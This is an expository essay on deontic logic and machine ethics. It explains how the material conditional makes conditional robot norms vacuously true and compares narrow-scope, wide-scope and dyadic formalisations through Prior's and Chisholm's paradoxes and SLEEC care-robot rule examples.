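# Conditional norms in machine ethics and the vacuous truth of the material conditional

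## How a false condition makes a norm true

A conditional norm has the form "if a stated condition holds, the agent ought to do such and such". Most of the norms that people write for robots take this form. For example, a care robot ought to call for help if its user has fallen, and a self-driving car ought to move aside if an ambulance comes up behind it. To reason about such norms, researchers in machine ethics draw heavily on deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Anyone who writes a conditional norm in a logical language has to choose a meaning for "if". The default in classical logic is the material conditional, on which "if C then A" is false only when C is true and A is false. This is awkward for norms, because a norm then comes out true whenever its condition is false, whether or not anybody ever adopted it. Logicians call a conditional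 vacuously true when it is true only because its condition is false.

### The fallen-user rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which engineers, lawyers and ethicists can together write rules for a robot. A basic rule consists of a trigger event, an optional test on things the robot can measure, and a response with an optional time limit. The paper's running example is a prototype home robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When the robot detects a human on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call within that time.

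Other care robots follow similar rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives IF … THEN … UNLESS rules for a robot that leads patients through physical exercises. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages the patient. The four-legged robot in *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) stops moving when its danger score gets high enough, asks "Are you okay?", and switches to emergency mode if the user does not confirm that they are safe before a deadline.

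For the logic, a simpler rule will do, without the deadline and the exception:

*If the user has fallen, the robot ought to call for help.*

Let f stand for "the user has fallen" and c for "the robot calls for help". The material conditional, written with an arrow, has this truth table:

| C | A | C → A |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

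The problem comes from the two bottom rows of the truth table, where C is false and C → A is true. They make C → A equivalent to "either C is false, or A is true", so a false C makes both C → A and C → ¬A true (where ¬ means "not"). *Probability Distinguishes Different Types of Conditional Statements* (2013), which uses A for the condition, shows with equations that if A is false, then A → B and A → ¬B both simplify to "true".

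### "Ought" as an operator

Deontic logicians write O for "it ought to be that", so if c is "the robot calls for help", Oc means "it ought to be that the robot calls for help". The best-known theory of this operator is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, revised November 2026) explains it with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Relative to any given world, the acceptable worlds are those where everything obligatory in the given world happens. Oc is true in a world if the robot calls for help in all the worlds acceptable relative to it. *Introduction*, a short survey of the field by McNamara and Prakken, describes these acceptable worlds as the ideal alternatives, "worlds where things go as they should".

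Suppose the kitchen is on fire, and in every ideal alternative the robot calls for help. Then Oc is true, even if the actual robot is standing in the hall with a flat battery. Agents can fail to do what they ought, so Oc does not imply c.

Standard deontic logic adds three principles about O to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional ought to be true, and its "if" part ought to be true, then so ought its "then" part.
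- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. This follows from the assumption that every world has at least one acceptable world, since no world contains both p and ¬p.
- If p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op. Few logicians defend this one on its merits; they accept it because it makes the system mathematically convenient.

The most direct way to write the fallen-user rule is f → Oc. Logicians call this the narrow-scope reading, because "ought" covers only the second half of the sentence, whereas in the wide-scope reading, O(f → c), it covers the whole conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally analysed conditional oughts with a one-place operator and a material conditional in the 1920s, and Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic in 1951, made a similar attempt that also failed. The narrow-scope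 form is still the natural first try, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses it to symbolise the duty to apologise if you break a promise.

### What follows when nobody has fallen

The user is sitting in an armchair, so f is false. In a truth table with f in the first column and Oc in the second, f is false only in the bottom two rows. The conditional f → Oc is true in both rows, so it is true here.

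That might look like the right answer, given that the designers did adopt this rule. But the derivation had a single premise, ¬f. The designers' decision played no part in it, and neither did anything about calling for help. Any other sentence could have stood where Oc stood. Writing m for "the robot plays music", the same premise gives each of these:

- f → Oc: if the user has fallen, the robot ought to call for help.
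- f → O¬c: if the user has fallen, the robot ought *not* to call for help.
- f → Om: if the user has fallen, the robot ought to play music.

While the user stays in the armchair, the material conditional makes any norm that begins "if the user has fallen" true. These include the norm that if the user has fallen, the robot ought to vacuum the stairs, and the norm that if the user has fallen, it ought to leave the stairs alone.

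Standard deontic logic rules out conflicting duties, so Oc and O¬c cannot both be true. It still allows the pair f → Oc and f → O¬c, because both conditionals are true whenever f is false. The pair also implies that f is false, since if f were true, Oc and O¬c would both follow. The pair is therefore logically equivalent to ¬f. In this formalism, a designer who enters both rules by mistake has made no mistake about duties, but has asserted that the user is not on the floor.

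Denying a norm causes a worse problem. A material conditional is false only in the second row of the table, so ¬(f → Oc) implies both f and ¬Oc. Denying the fallen-user rule in this notation therefore implies that the user has fallen. If a design team sensibly rejects the music rule and an engineer records the decision as ¬(f → Om), the robot's knowledge base implies f. Because the team adopted f → Oc, the knowledge base also implies Oc. The robot ought to call for help, and the only ground for this is that the team rejected the music rule. If the sensors report that the user is in the armchair, the knowledge base contains a contradiction, which in classical logic implies every statement.

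Recording nothing about rules the team has not adopted would stop the false alarm, but it would not stop the unwanted norms. For example, two rules with opposite conditions might be "if the user has fallen, the robot ought to play music" and "if the user has not fallen, the robot ought to lock the front door". At every moment one of the two conditions is false, so at least one of the rules is true under any policy.

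Deontic logicians have long known about this. In a standard example, Jones may or may not go to help his neighbours, and the norm is "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them he is coming". If we write this as a material conditional with "ought" in the second half, it follows from the mere fact that Jones does not go, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In English it plainly does not follow. The entry reports virtually universal agreement that a one-place "ought" combined with a material conditional cannot faithfully represent conditional norms like this one. Opinions differ on what should replace the combination. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) is typical in considering both the narrow-scope and the wide-scope definition of conditional obligation and calling neither satisfactory.

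### Is "ought" to blame, or "if"?

McNamara and Prakken mention a school that treats results like the one about Jones as paradoxes of material implication and leaves the deontic operator unchanged. This diagnosis looks right for the unwanted norms above, because the derivations of f → Oc, f → O¬c and f → Om used no principle about O. They would still be valid if O meant "it is rumoured that". Only the equivalence between the opposed pair and ¬f needed a deontic principle, the one that excludes conflicts.

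If that is correct, the problem should remain under a weaker theory of "ought". Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) provide a test in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, which concerns an artificial agent that has to choose an action when its norms may conflict and its information may be incomplete or wrong. They start from Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, a very weak system that, unlike the standard one, lets an action be both obligatory and forbidden. In an early remark, they consider defining "φ is obligatory given ψ" as ψ → Oφ. They grant that this definition has the advantage of factual detachment, which lets the agent infer the plain obligation from the conditional norm and the truth of its condition. But they reject it because ψ → Oφ is true in every state where ψ is false. They call it inadequate where the obligation "essentially depends on the condition",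 and instead build a logic in which the designer lists the conditional norms explicitly.

Under the weaker "ought", the opposed pair no longer implies that the user is safe, but the vacuous norms are still true.

Engesser and Ciabattoni make the remark in a few lines and don't dwell on what the definition would do to an agent, but their setting suggests two effects. They want agents to have beliefs about norms as well as facts, and they assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. With the material definition, a car that believes there is no cyclist to its right would therefore believe every norm whose condition is that a cyclist is there, including a norm to swerve into the cyclist. They also allow the existence of one norm to be the condition of another. Suppose a manufacturer adds a safeguard that if the robot has a rule to play music to a fallen user, it ought to report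 a fault. On the material reading, whenever nobody has fallen, the robot counts as having that rule and so ought to report a fault.

### Existence, force and compliance

The formula f → Oc is tempting partly because saying that a norm "holds" can mean that it exists, that it is currently in force, or that the robot has complied with it. Several formal accounts of norms for artificial agents distinguish these meanings, though in different terms.

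Whether a rule exists depends on what somebody has laid down. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) counts a rule as valid with respect to a situation if somebody enacted it by the time the situation began and nobody repealed it before the situation ended. The definition does not require the rule's condition to come true, so a fire regulation can exist in a building that never burns.

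A norm is in force when it exists and its condition holds. Engesser and Ciabattoni call such a norm "in effect", while *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) says that the condition "activates" the norm. In one of Engesser and Ciabattoni's driving examples, a norm forbids the car to move right if a cyclist is there. In the version with no cyclist, the norm exists but is not in force. They list the conditional prohibition among the true facts and the plain prohibition on moving right among the false ones.

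Compliance depends on what the agent then does. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), an agent violates an obligation if, while the norm is active, the agent lets a deadline pass without bringing about the required result. Engesser and Ciabattoni's definition of violation has no deadlines and is easier to compare with the truth table. Under it, an agent violates a conditional obligation when the obligation exists, its condition is true and its content is false. For the fallen-user rule, that means the rule exists, f is true and c is false.

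We can ask all three questions about the quiet afternoon, once for the rule the designers adopted and once for the rule they rejected.

| Nobody has fallen | "Call for help" (adopted) | "Play music" (turned down) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the norm exist? | yes | no |
| Is it in force? | no | no |
| Has the robot violated it? | no | no |
| Truth value as a material conditional | true | true |

The bottom row is the same for both rules. That is acceptable if the question is whether the robot has complied, since it has violated neither rule. If the question is whether the rule exists, the row is wrong for the music rule, and if the question is whether the rule is in force, it is wrong for both.

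The material conditional correctly describes compliance, provided that one leaves out the "ought". Given that the fallen-user rule exists, the robot violates it when f is true and c is false. It avoids violation in every other case, and those are the cases in which f → c is true. When nobody has fallen, f → c is vacuously true, and the robot complies vacuously, meaning that it avoids violating the rule only because the condition never held. A monitor that records "no violation" for the afternoon is accurate, though one may doubt that the robot deserves any credit for that record.

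The formula f → Oc looks almost the same as f → c but behaves differently. Suppose the user falls at three o'clock, the duty to call for help comes into force, and the robot does nothing. Then f and Oc are true and c is false, so f → Oc is true while f → c is false. This is the right result, because the rule still exists and the robot has broken it. The formula for the music rule, f → Om, was true until three o'clock because f was false. At three o'clock f becomes true, and since there is no duty to play music, f → Om becomes false. If the truth of the formula meant that the rule existed, the music rule would have existed until the user fell and then ceased to exist.

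Standard deontic logic also has no direct way to express whether a norm exists. Many philosophers distinguish a norm from a normative proposition, which is a report that a norm exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour". The official can create a permission by saying this, while a passer-by who uses the same words only reports the town's regulation. McNamara and Prakken attribute to Carlos Alchourrón the view that only a logic of such reports can rest on truth. If f → Oc can be true or false at all, then, it is most naturally read as a report about a rulebook, and its truth ought to depend on that rulebook. Under the material conditional, its truth can instead depend on whether someone is sitting in an armchair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that standard deontic logic was not designed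 to represent explicitly stated obligations, and describes one repair, an extra operator read as "according to the normative system". This operator settles which sentences belong to the system, but not what "if" means in them.

Designers need to know whether rules conflict before the conditions in those rules are met. Calinescu and colleagues have tools that search a set of rules for conflicts, which they define as pairs of rules that no implementation of the robot could always obey. In their example, the fallen-user rule conflicts with a rule to call emergency support when the smoke alarm goes off. If the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds shortly afterwards, one rule forbids the call that the other requires. Before the user falls or the alarm sounds, both conditions are false. If the rules are read as material conditionals and evaluated in that situation, both are true, and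 so are rules with the same conditions and opposite requirements. The truth values therefore don't reveal the conflict, and the tools have to check situations that have not occurred to find it.

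## Why moving "ought" to the front does not help

The truth of f → Oc can depend on whether the user has actually fallen. An obvious repair is the wide-scope formula O(f → c), "it ought to be that, if the user has fallen, the robot calls for help". This is true when f → c holds in every ideal world, so its truth no longer depends on what happens in the actual living room. While the user sits in the armchair, f is false, but that does not make O(f → c) true, or O(f → m), the rule about playing music that the designers rejected. O(f → m) is false if there is even one ideal world in which the user has fallen and the robot plays no music.

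Presumably nobody lies injured on the floor in an ideal world, so suppose it ought to be that the user does not fall (O¬f). Then f is false in every ideal world, which makes f → c, f → ¬c and f → m all vacuously true in each of them. The unwanted norms therefore return as O(f → ¬c) and O(f → m).

### Forbidden conditions and duties that hold anyway

Standard deontic logic has a rule, often called inheritance, that if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. Since C → A follows from ¬C, and also from A, inheritance yields two theorems:

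- O¬C → O(C → A). If the condition is forbidden, every norm with that condition is true.
- OA → O(C → A). If something is obligatory anyway, it is obligatory under every condition.

Gabriel Uzquiano's online chapter *Deontic Logic* derives both theorems and illustrates the first with neighbours. You ought not to disturb them, but it should not follow that, if you do disturb them, you ought to argue with them. McNamara (2010), in *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment (Prior 1954)*, illustrates the second by supposing that I am obligated to call you. It follows that standing on my head commits me to calling you. This seems less serious, because I ought to call you whether or not I stand on my head, so the extra norm won't lead me astray even if nobody ever laid it down.

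The first theorem is the more serious problem, and it brings back the narrow-scope form's problems with conflicting and rejected rules. If a designer mistakenly enters both O(f → c) and O(f → ¬c), the two together are logically equivalent to O¬f, which means that the user ought not to fall. A team that rejects the music rule by entering ¬O(f → m) implies that it is permissible for the user to be on the floor, because the formula requires an ideal world in which the user has fallen and no music plays. If the knowledge base also contains O¬f, this entry makes it inconsistent.

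Wide scope therefore works best when the condition violates no norm, as when the doorbell rings, and worst for contrary-to-duty norms, which apply when an agent has violated another norm. A robot needs contrary-to-duty norms whenever it has made a mistake.

### Prior's paradox

The wide-scope form is as old as modern deontic logic. In *Deontic Logic* (1951), von Wright used it to define commitment. Doing one act commits us to another if the implication of the two acts is obligatory. Making a promise, for example, commits us to keeping it. Letters in this system name kinds of act, such as theft, rather than sentences, so the narrow-scope formula is ungrammatical. One of his laws of commitment is that doing what is permitted can never commit us to doing what is forbidden.

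Arthur Prior found a less welcome law in a two-page note, *The Paradoxes of Derived Obligation* (1954). If stealing is forbidden, then so is stealing without committing adultery. On von Wright's definition, this means that stealing commits us to adultery. According to Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, Prior thought this suggested a "might-as-well-be-hanged-for-a-sheep-as-a-lamb morality". Prior also pointed out that when a wrong act really does commit us to making amends, failing to make them is a further wrong. But a thief does nothing further wrong by not committing adultery.

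Von Wright accepted in 1956 that this was a real difficulty, withdrew the definition and introduced the first system of dyadic obligation, in which O(A|C) is a single operator. He described Roderick Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) as a "challenging expression of dissatisfaction" with how things stood. Von Wright published a new dyadic system in 1964 and corrected it in 1965. Its two main principles were that duties under the same condition can be combined and separated, and that a duty holds under the condition "C or D" exactly when it holds under C and also under D. Forbidding C no longer yields O(A|C) for every A.

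Prior's paradox has the same structure as one that Alf Ross found in 1941, in which "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail the letter or burn it". If we replace "mail the letter" with "not steal" and "burn it" with "commit adultery", the conclusion becomes "you ought not to steal, or else commit adultery", which is the wide-scope conditional in another notation. In *Deontic Logics* (1967), von Wright changed the diagnosis again, holding that there are several concepts of obligation and that the paradoxes come from confusing them. Under one of these concepts, an act is obligatory if at least *one* way of omitting it is forbidden, and Prior's result does not follow. However, the matching concept of permission has the odd result that permission to enjoy life implies permission to enjoy life and commit murder.

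In *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions*, von Wright criticized the wide-scope formula because of Prior's paradox and the narrow-scope formula because of its vacuous truths. He proposed replacing the material conditional with statements about necessary and sufficient conditions. Hansen reports that von Wright later returned to the wide-scope formula and dismissed Prior's paradox as a variant of Ross's.

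### Weakening inheritance, or accepting the result

Both theorems depend on inheritance, a rule that Sven Danielsson proposed weakening in 2005. It ordinarily lets us pass from "A and B ought both to be" to "A ought to be". Danielsson allowed this step only if, supposing A is false, B could still be either true or false. To get Prior's result, we rewrite "you do not steal" as "if you steal, you commit adultery, *and* you do not steal", then drop the second half. But the first half is false only if you have stolen, in which case the second half cannot be true, so Danielsson's restriction blocks the step.

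Hansen shows that a single unrelated duty is enough to bring the paradox back. Suppose you also ought to write a letter. "You do not steal, and you write the letter" is equivalent to a conjunction of these two parts:

1. If you steal, you commit adultery.
2. If you steal, you do not commit adultery, and in any case you write the letter.

A faithful thief makes the first part false. Such a thief may or may not write the letter, so the second part can be true or false. The restriction is satisfied, and stealing again commits you to adultery. This objection is serious because few agents have only one duty.

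Hansen suggests that one might agree on what O means and stop worrying. On one reading, which Hansen finds in Stig Kanger and in Alchourrón and Bulygin, OA means that A is necessary for satisfying all the demands of some authority. Prior's formula is then harmless, because if you cannot satisfy all the demands while stealing, you cannot satisfy them while stealing and staying faithful. That seems right as an account of compliance. But a designer who wants to know whether the rulebook contains a rule about playing music to fallen users still gets the answer "yes" whenever falls are forbidden.

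### The broken promise

Chisholm's paper made things worse for both scopes at once. The original example has four sentences: Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them; and he does not go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version with a promise, adapted from Prakken and Sergot. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see this friend on Saturdays. Then:

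1. You ought to keep the promise.
2. If you keep it, you ought not to apologise on Saturday.
3. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
4. You do not keep it.

These sentences look consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let k be "you keep the promise" and a be "you apologise". The first sentence is Ok and the fourth is ¬k. Each conditional can take either scope:

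| | Wide scope | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | O(k → ¬a) | k → O¬a |
| Sentence 3 | O(¬k → a) | ¬k → Oa |

Chisholm's wording suggests wide scope for sentence 2 and narrow scope for sentence 3. From Ok and O(k → ¬a) we get O¬a, so you ought not to apologise. From ¬k and ¬k → Oa we get Oa, so you ought to apologise. Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts, so the four formulas are inconsistent. The conflict arises because one duty is derived from what you ought to have done and the other from what you did, and it does not involve vacuous truth. Later proposals also divide over these two kinds of detachment.

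If we give both conditionals wide scope, the contradiction disappears, but sentence 3, now O(¬k → a), follows from sentence 1, Ok. This is Prior's paradox. Breaking the promise is forbidden, so ¬k is false in every ideal world and ¬k → a is vacuously true there. The opposite norm, that you ought *not* to apologise if you break the promise, also follows from sentence 1, because ¬k → ¬a is vacuously true in the same worlds.

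If "ought" has narrow scope in both sentences, sentence 2 is k → O¬a, which follows from ¬k. You did not keep the promise, so its condition is false and it is vacuously true. The remaining combination, narrow scope for sentence 2 and wide scope for sentence 3, has both defects.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why few people keep Chisholm's combination by giving up the principle that duties never conflict. We could still derive that you ought to apologise and ought not to, though nothing in the story suggests such a dilemma. The two duties would also combine into a duty to do something contradictory, which by inheritance implies a duty to do anything at all, so everything would be both obligatory and forbidden.

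### Four tests for a better conditional

José Carmo and Andrew Jones drew up a longer list of requirements for a solution in 2002. They wanted, for instance, both conditionals to have the same logical form, and they wanted the form of each sentence not to depend on which other sentences are present. Four tests are enough to compare the proposals for robot norms:

- **Consistency.** The four formulas do not contradict each other.
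- **Independence.** None of them follows from the rest.
- **A usable duty after the violation.** Once you have broken the promise, you can conclude that you ought to apologise.
- **No duty to keep the promise and apologise.** Logicians call this unwanted duty the pragmatic oddity. It arises when Ok and Oa combine into O(k ∧ a), a duty to keep your promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

The four formalisations do badly:

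| Scope of sentences 2 and 3 | Consistent? | Independent? | Duty to apologise? | Avoids the oddity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide, narrow | no | yes | yes, and its opposite | no |
| both wide | yes | no | no, the opposite | yes |
| both narrow | yes | no | yes | no |
| narrow, wide | yes | no | no | yes |

The second row is the most worrying for a designer because Ok and O(k → ¬a) still give O¬a after you break the promise. For example, a care robot ought to deliver a pill at eight, ought not to alert the nurse if it delivers the pill, and ought to alert the nurse if it does not. If both conditionals have wide scope, a robot that has missed the delivery still ought not to alert the nurse.

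The third row's consistency depends on the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that James Forrester published in 1984, in which John Doe ought not to kill his mother; if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently; and he does kill her. On the narrow-scope reading, it follows that Doe ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so by inheritance Doe ought to kill her, which contradicts the first premise. The promise example avoids this contradiction only because apologising does not logically imply having broken a promise.

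A dyadic operator does not automatically solve the problem either. Von Wright's 1964 system can represent the promise example as O(k), O(¬a|k) and O(a|¬k), where O(k) is a duty under any condition whatever. These formulas are consistent and independent. But the condition in O(k) is equivalent to "k or ¬k", and by von Wright's second principle a duty under that condition is also a duty under ¬k. So, given that you break the promise, you ought to keep it. By his first principle, this combines with O(a|¬k) to imply that, given that you break the promise, you ought to keep it and apologise. The formal language in *Deontic Logics* also excludes formulas that mix plain facts with duties, so you cannot derive a plain duty to apologise from ¬k.

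Loewer and Belzer nevertheless say in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that Chisholm's paradox is important because it persuaded people that deontic reasoning needs a dyadic operator. The best-known later version of this operator ranks worlds and uses the best ones in which the condition holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a special operator is necessary or whether an ordinary "ought" with a better "if" would do.

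### Narrow scope in a theorem prover

People who build reasoning software sometimes have to choose a scope for conditional norms before that question is settled. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translated standard deontic logic into a form that the general-purpose theorem prover Hyper can process. They chose the narrow scope, mainly because the wide-scope form does not allow factual detachment, meaning that P and O(P → Q) together do not imply OQ. A robot with the wide-scope fallen-user rule could see the user on the floor and still have no duty to call for help.

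Furbach and colleagues tested the choice of scope on a variant of Chisholm's example in which someone ought not to steal but does, ought to be punished if he steals, and ought not to be punished if he does not. Hyper took 0.03 seconds, not counting the translation, to find the mixed-scope version inconsistent. To test independence, they removed a formula, added its negation and checked for a contradiction. This showed that when both conditionals have wide scope, the norm requiring punishment follows from the ban on stealing. When both have narrow scope, the norm against punishing the innocent follows from the fact that he stole. They still preferred the narrow version because it is the only one of the three that is consistent and treats both conditionals as they recommend.

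Their second example concerns two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication. Ethical codes appear as conditions, as in "if code J holds, the first robot ought to end life support". Hyper confirmed that, of the four codes, only the one that forbids both actions guarantees the best outcome. Narrow scope suits this kind of query because one assumes that a code is in operation and asks what follows. It would not suit a query about which duties a code contains when it is not in operation, since every conditional with that code as its condition would then be true.

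The theft example also shows a problem with narrow scope when its condition is true. Furbach and colleagues count it as an advantage of their version that if the person steals in the actual world, he is punished in the ideal ones. But he ought not to steal, so in those ideal worlds he is punished without having stolen anything.

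## The case for keeping the material conditional

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) give the strongest defence of the material conditional for robots in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. They write SLEEC rules (named for the initials of the five adjectives in the title), such as the fallen-user rule, in ordinary propositional logic, without an "ought" operator. They grant that specialised logics are valuable for complex norms, but argue that SLEEC rules don't need them, and that a robot can therefore reason about its duties with existing software.

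### The curtain rule

Their main example is a rule for a robot in a nursing home:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them,
- *unless* the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why,
- *unless* the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

The rule can be written with six variables. The robot's sensors determine the values of a ("the user asks"), d ("the user is dressed") and h ("the user is highly distressed"). The other three each stand for a whole sentence about a duty: o is "the robot has a duty to open the curtains", n is "the robot has a duty not to open them", and s is "the robot has a duty to say why not". The logic itself allows o and n to both be true.

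"Unless" is hard to translate because it can suggest more than it states. Troquard and colleagues argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not mean that the robot keeps them closed if the user is undressed. They use a test from the philosopher Paul Grice: if a sentence merely suggests something, a speaker can cancel the suggestion without self-contradiction. For example, someone who says that Ana will attend the meeting unless she is in Rome can add that she might join remotely from Rome. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine in defining "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, which covers only cases where the exception does not apply. The longer phrase "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" adds what happens when the exception does apply, and becomes (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

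We can now build the formula from the inside out:

1. The robot keeps the curtains closed and explains, unless the user is distressed, in which case it opens them: (¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (h → o).
2. Step 1 says what to do if the user is undressed. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains: (d → o) ∧ (¬d → step 1).
3. All of this applies only if the user asks: a → step 2.
4. Wherever the result has the form "if p, then if q, then r", we replace it with "if p and q, then r".

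This gives the compiled rule:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

One advantage of the material conditional is that it lets a designer flatten nested exceptions, because "if A, then if B, then C" is equivalent to "if A and B, then C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) calls this equivalence import-export, and reports Gibbard's proof that no conditional with stronger truth conditions obeys it. A designer who adopts a stronger "if" therefore can't count on flattening exceptions this way.

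Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to treating "unless" as a logical connective because "p unless q unless r" could mean p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent. They prefer to write the rule as a chain: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. The wording is ambiguous, but the compiled formula already fixes how the clauses nest. The chain also leaves out the request, so taken literally, it has the robot open the curtains whenever the user is dressed.

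They also argue that two truth values are too few for words like "dressed" and "highly distressed". In one of their examples, a user wears one sock and a hat, which score 0.12 and 0.11. The total of 0.23 is below the user's threshold of 0.8, so the user counts as undressed. But this calculation ends in a yes or no before the robot applies the rule. For "dressed", at least, the proposal changes only what goes into the conditional.

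### Which duties follow

The robot finds its duties by combining the compiled rule with its sensor reports and checking whether o, n or s follows. A duty follows if it is true under every assignment of truth values that makes the rule and the reports true. Suppose the user has asked the robot to open the curtains.

- **The user is dressed.** The first part of the formula gives o. The other two parts have false conditions, so they are vacuously true and contribute nothing. It makes no difference whether the user is distressed.
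- **The user is undressed and not highly distressed.** The second part gives n and s, so the robot ought to leave the curtains closed and say why.
- **The user is undressed and highly distressed.** The third part gives o.

Troquard and colleagues also check that the robot doesn't acquire spurious duties. For instance, when the user is undressed and calm, o does not follow, because the rule and the reports are all true if n and s are true and o is false.

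The same check gives the right answer when nobody has asked. In that case a is false, so all three parts of the formula are vacuously true. The formula stays true even if o, n and s are all false, so none of them follows, and the robot has no duty concerning the curtains.

So the robot can get its duties right without considering which conditionals are true. Let m now stand for "the robot has a duty to play music". While nobody is asking, a is false, so a → m is true and the robot could derive it from ¬a. To derive m, it would also need a, but it can derive a → m this way only because a is false. In general, whatever follows from the rules and observations was already implicit in them, so adding it to the knowledge base cannot produce a new duty, even when it is an unwanted norm like a → m.

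The argument assumes that the robot discards what it has derived whenever its observations change. Suppose that at noon it derives a → m from the fact that nobody is asking, and saves the conditional as a rule. When the user asks for the curtains at one o'clock, a becomes true and the saved rule gives the robot a duty to play music. A robot with a fixed list avoids this if it saves only the rules that people gave it.

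### Speed and software

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, even if every condition and every duty is a single variable or its negation. Roughly, one assignment of truth values is enough to show that a duty does not follow, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. They prove this by showing that the rules can encode any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem built from clauses like "p or q or r". That clause becomes the rule "if not p, then r, unless q", with nothing required in the exceptional case. The difficulty does not come from translating the rules into logic, since the formula's length grows at most with the square of the rule's length.

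The problem becomes tractable if every condition is a negated variable and every duty is an unnegated one. The curtain rule fits this pattern if we replace a and h with variables for "nobody asks" and "the user is not highly distressed", and split n ∧ s into two duties. The task is even easier for a robot whose sensors determine whether each condition holds, as long as its duties are simple ones like these, because it can fill in the truth values and read off the result.

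Any off-the-shelf solver for propositional logic can do this reasoning. Troquard and colleagues also write the curtain rule in answer set programming and in the programming language Prolog, which handles rules about several people more easily. In another example, a post office calls customers in numerical order, but customers can agree to let someone with a disability go first. Ana has number 3 and gives priority to blind people, and Luc, who is blind, has number 5. When Ana's turn comes, the program calls Luc and thanks Ana.

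*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses the same translation in a working controller for the exercise robot's rules. In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the controller produced the expected duties every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, including less than two to evaluate the rules. With artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. At 39 rules, the size of the largest published rule set the paper considers, evaluation took about 15 milliseconds.

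These results are a good practical argument for the material conditional, but a weaker argument for its truth table. The expected answers in the tests came from the same formal reading of the rules, so the tests check whether the software follows that reading, not whether the reading is correct. The controller also turns each rule into a program instruction that sets a duty when its condition is true and otherwise does nothing. This uses only one property of the material conditional, factual detachment, so any "if" that allows factual detachment could have passed the same tests.

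### Where a fixed rule list can go wrong

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a robot has a rule that it ought to open the curtains when a dressed user asks. The designers add a rule that it ought not to open them if the user has had eye surgery, because the doctor wants the room dark. If a dressed user who has had the surgery asks for the curtains to be opened, the old rule still requires the robot to open them, and the new one forbids it. To make the surgery an exception, the designers have to add "and the user has not had eye surgery" to the conditions of the old rule and every other rule that the surgery affects.

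We also can't detect the clash in the logic unless someone states that o and n exclude each other. The exercise robot's model includes such a statement, which says that the robot must never have to open and close the door at once. But if we add a similar statement to the curtain rules, together they imply that no dressed user will ever ask for open curtains after eye surgery, just as the two opposed fallen-user rules implied that nobody had fallen. Automated tools can find some of these problems in advance. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), for example, looks for rules that nobody could trigger without violating some rule.

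A missing exception can be dangerous. Calinescu and colleagues found that their own fallen-user rule lacked one. The rule forbade the robot to call emergency support if the user did not assent, so the robot could never call for help for an unconscious user, who cannot assent. They limited the prohibition to users who are responsive but do not assent, which means the robot also needs a way to detect whether a user responds. A different conditional might have made the exception easier to add, but someone would still have had to think of it.

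The order of the exceptions matters too. The exercise robot's rule has two more exceptions after the one for too few repetitions. If the robot has already encouraged the patient, it should ask how they want to continue, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it should suspend the session and alert the nurse. The controller nests these as in the curtain rule, so it checks the third exception only if the first two apply. If a patient completes every repetition but gets hurt, the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise. The designers chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and say that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. If the clauses were grouped so that the last exception took priority whenever it was true, the robot would alert the nurse. For the curtain rule, both groupings give the same duties in every case.

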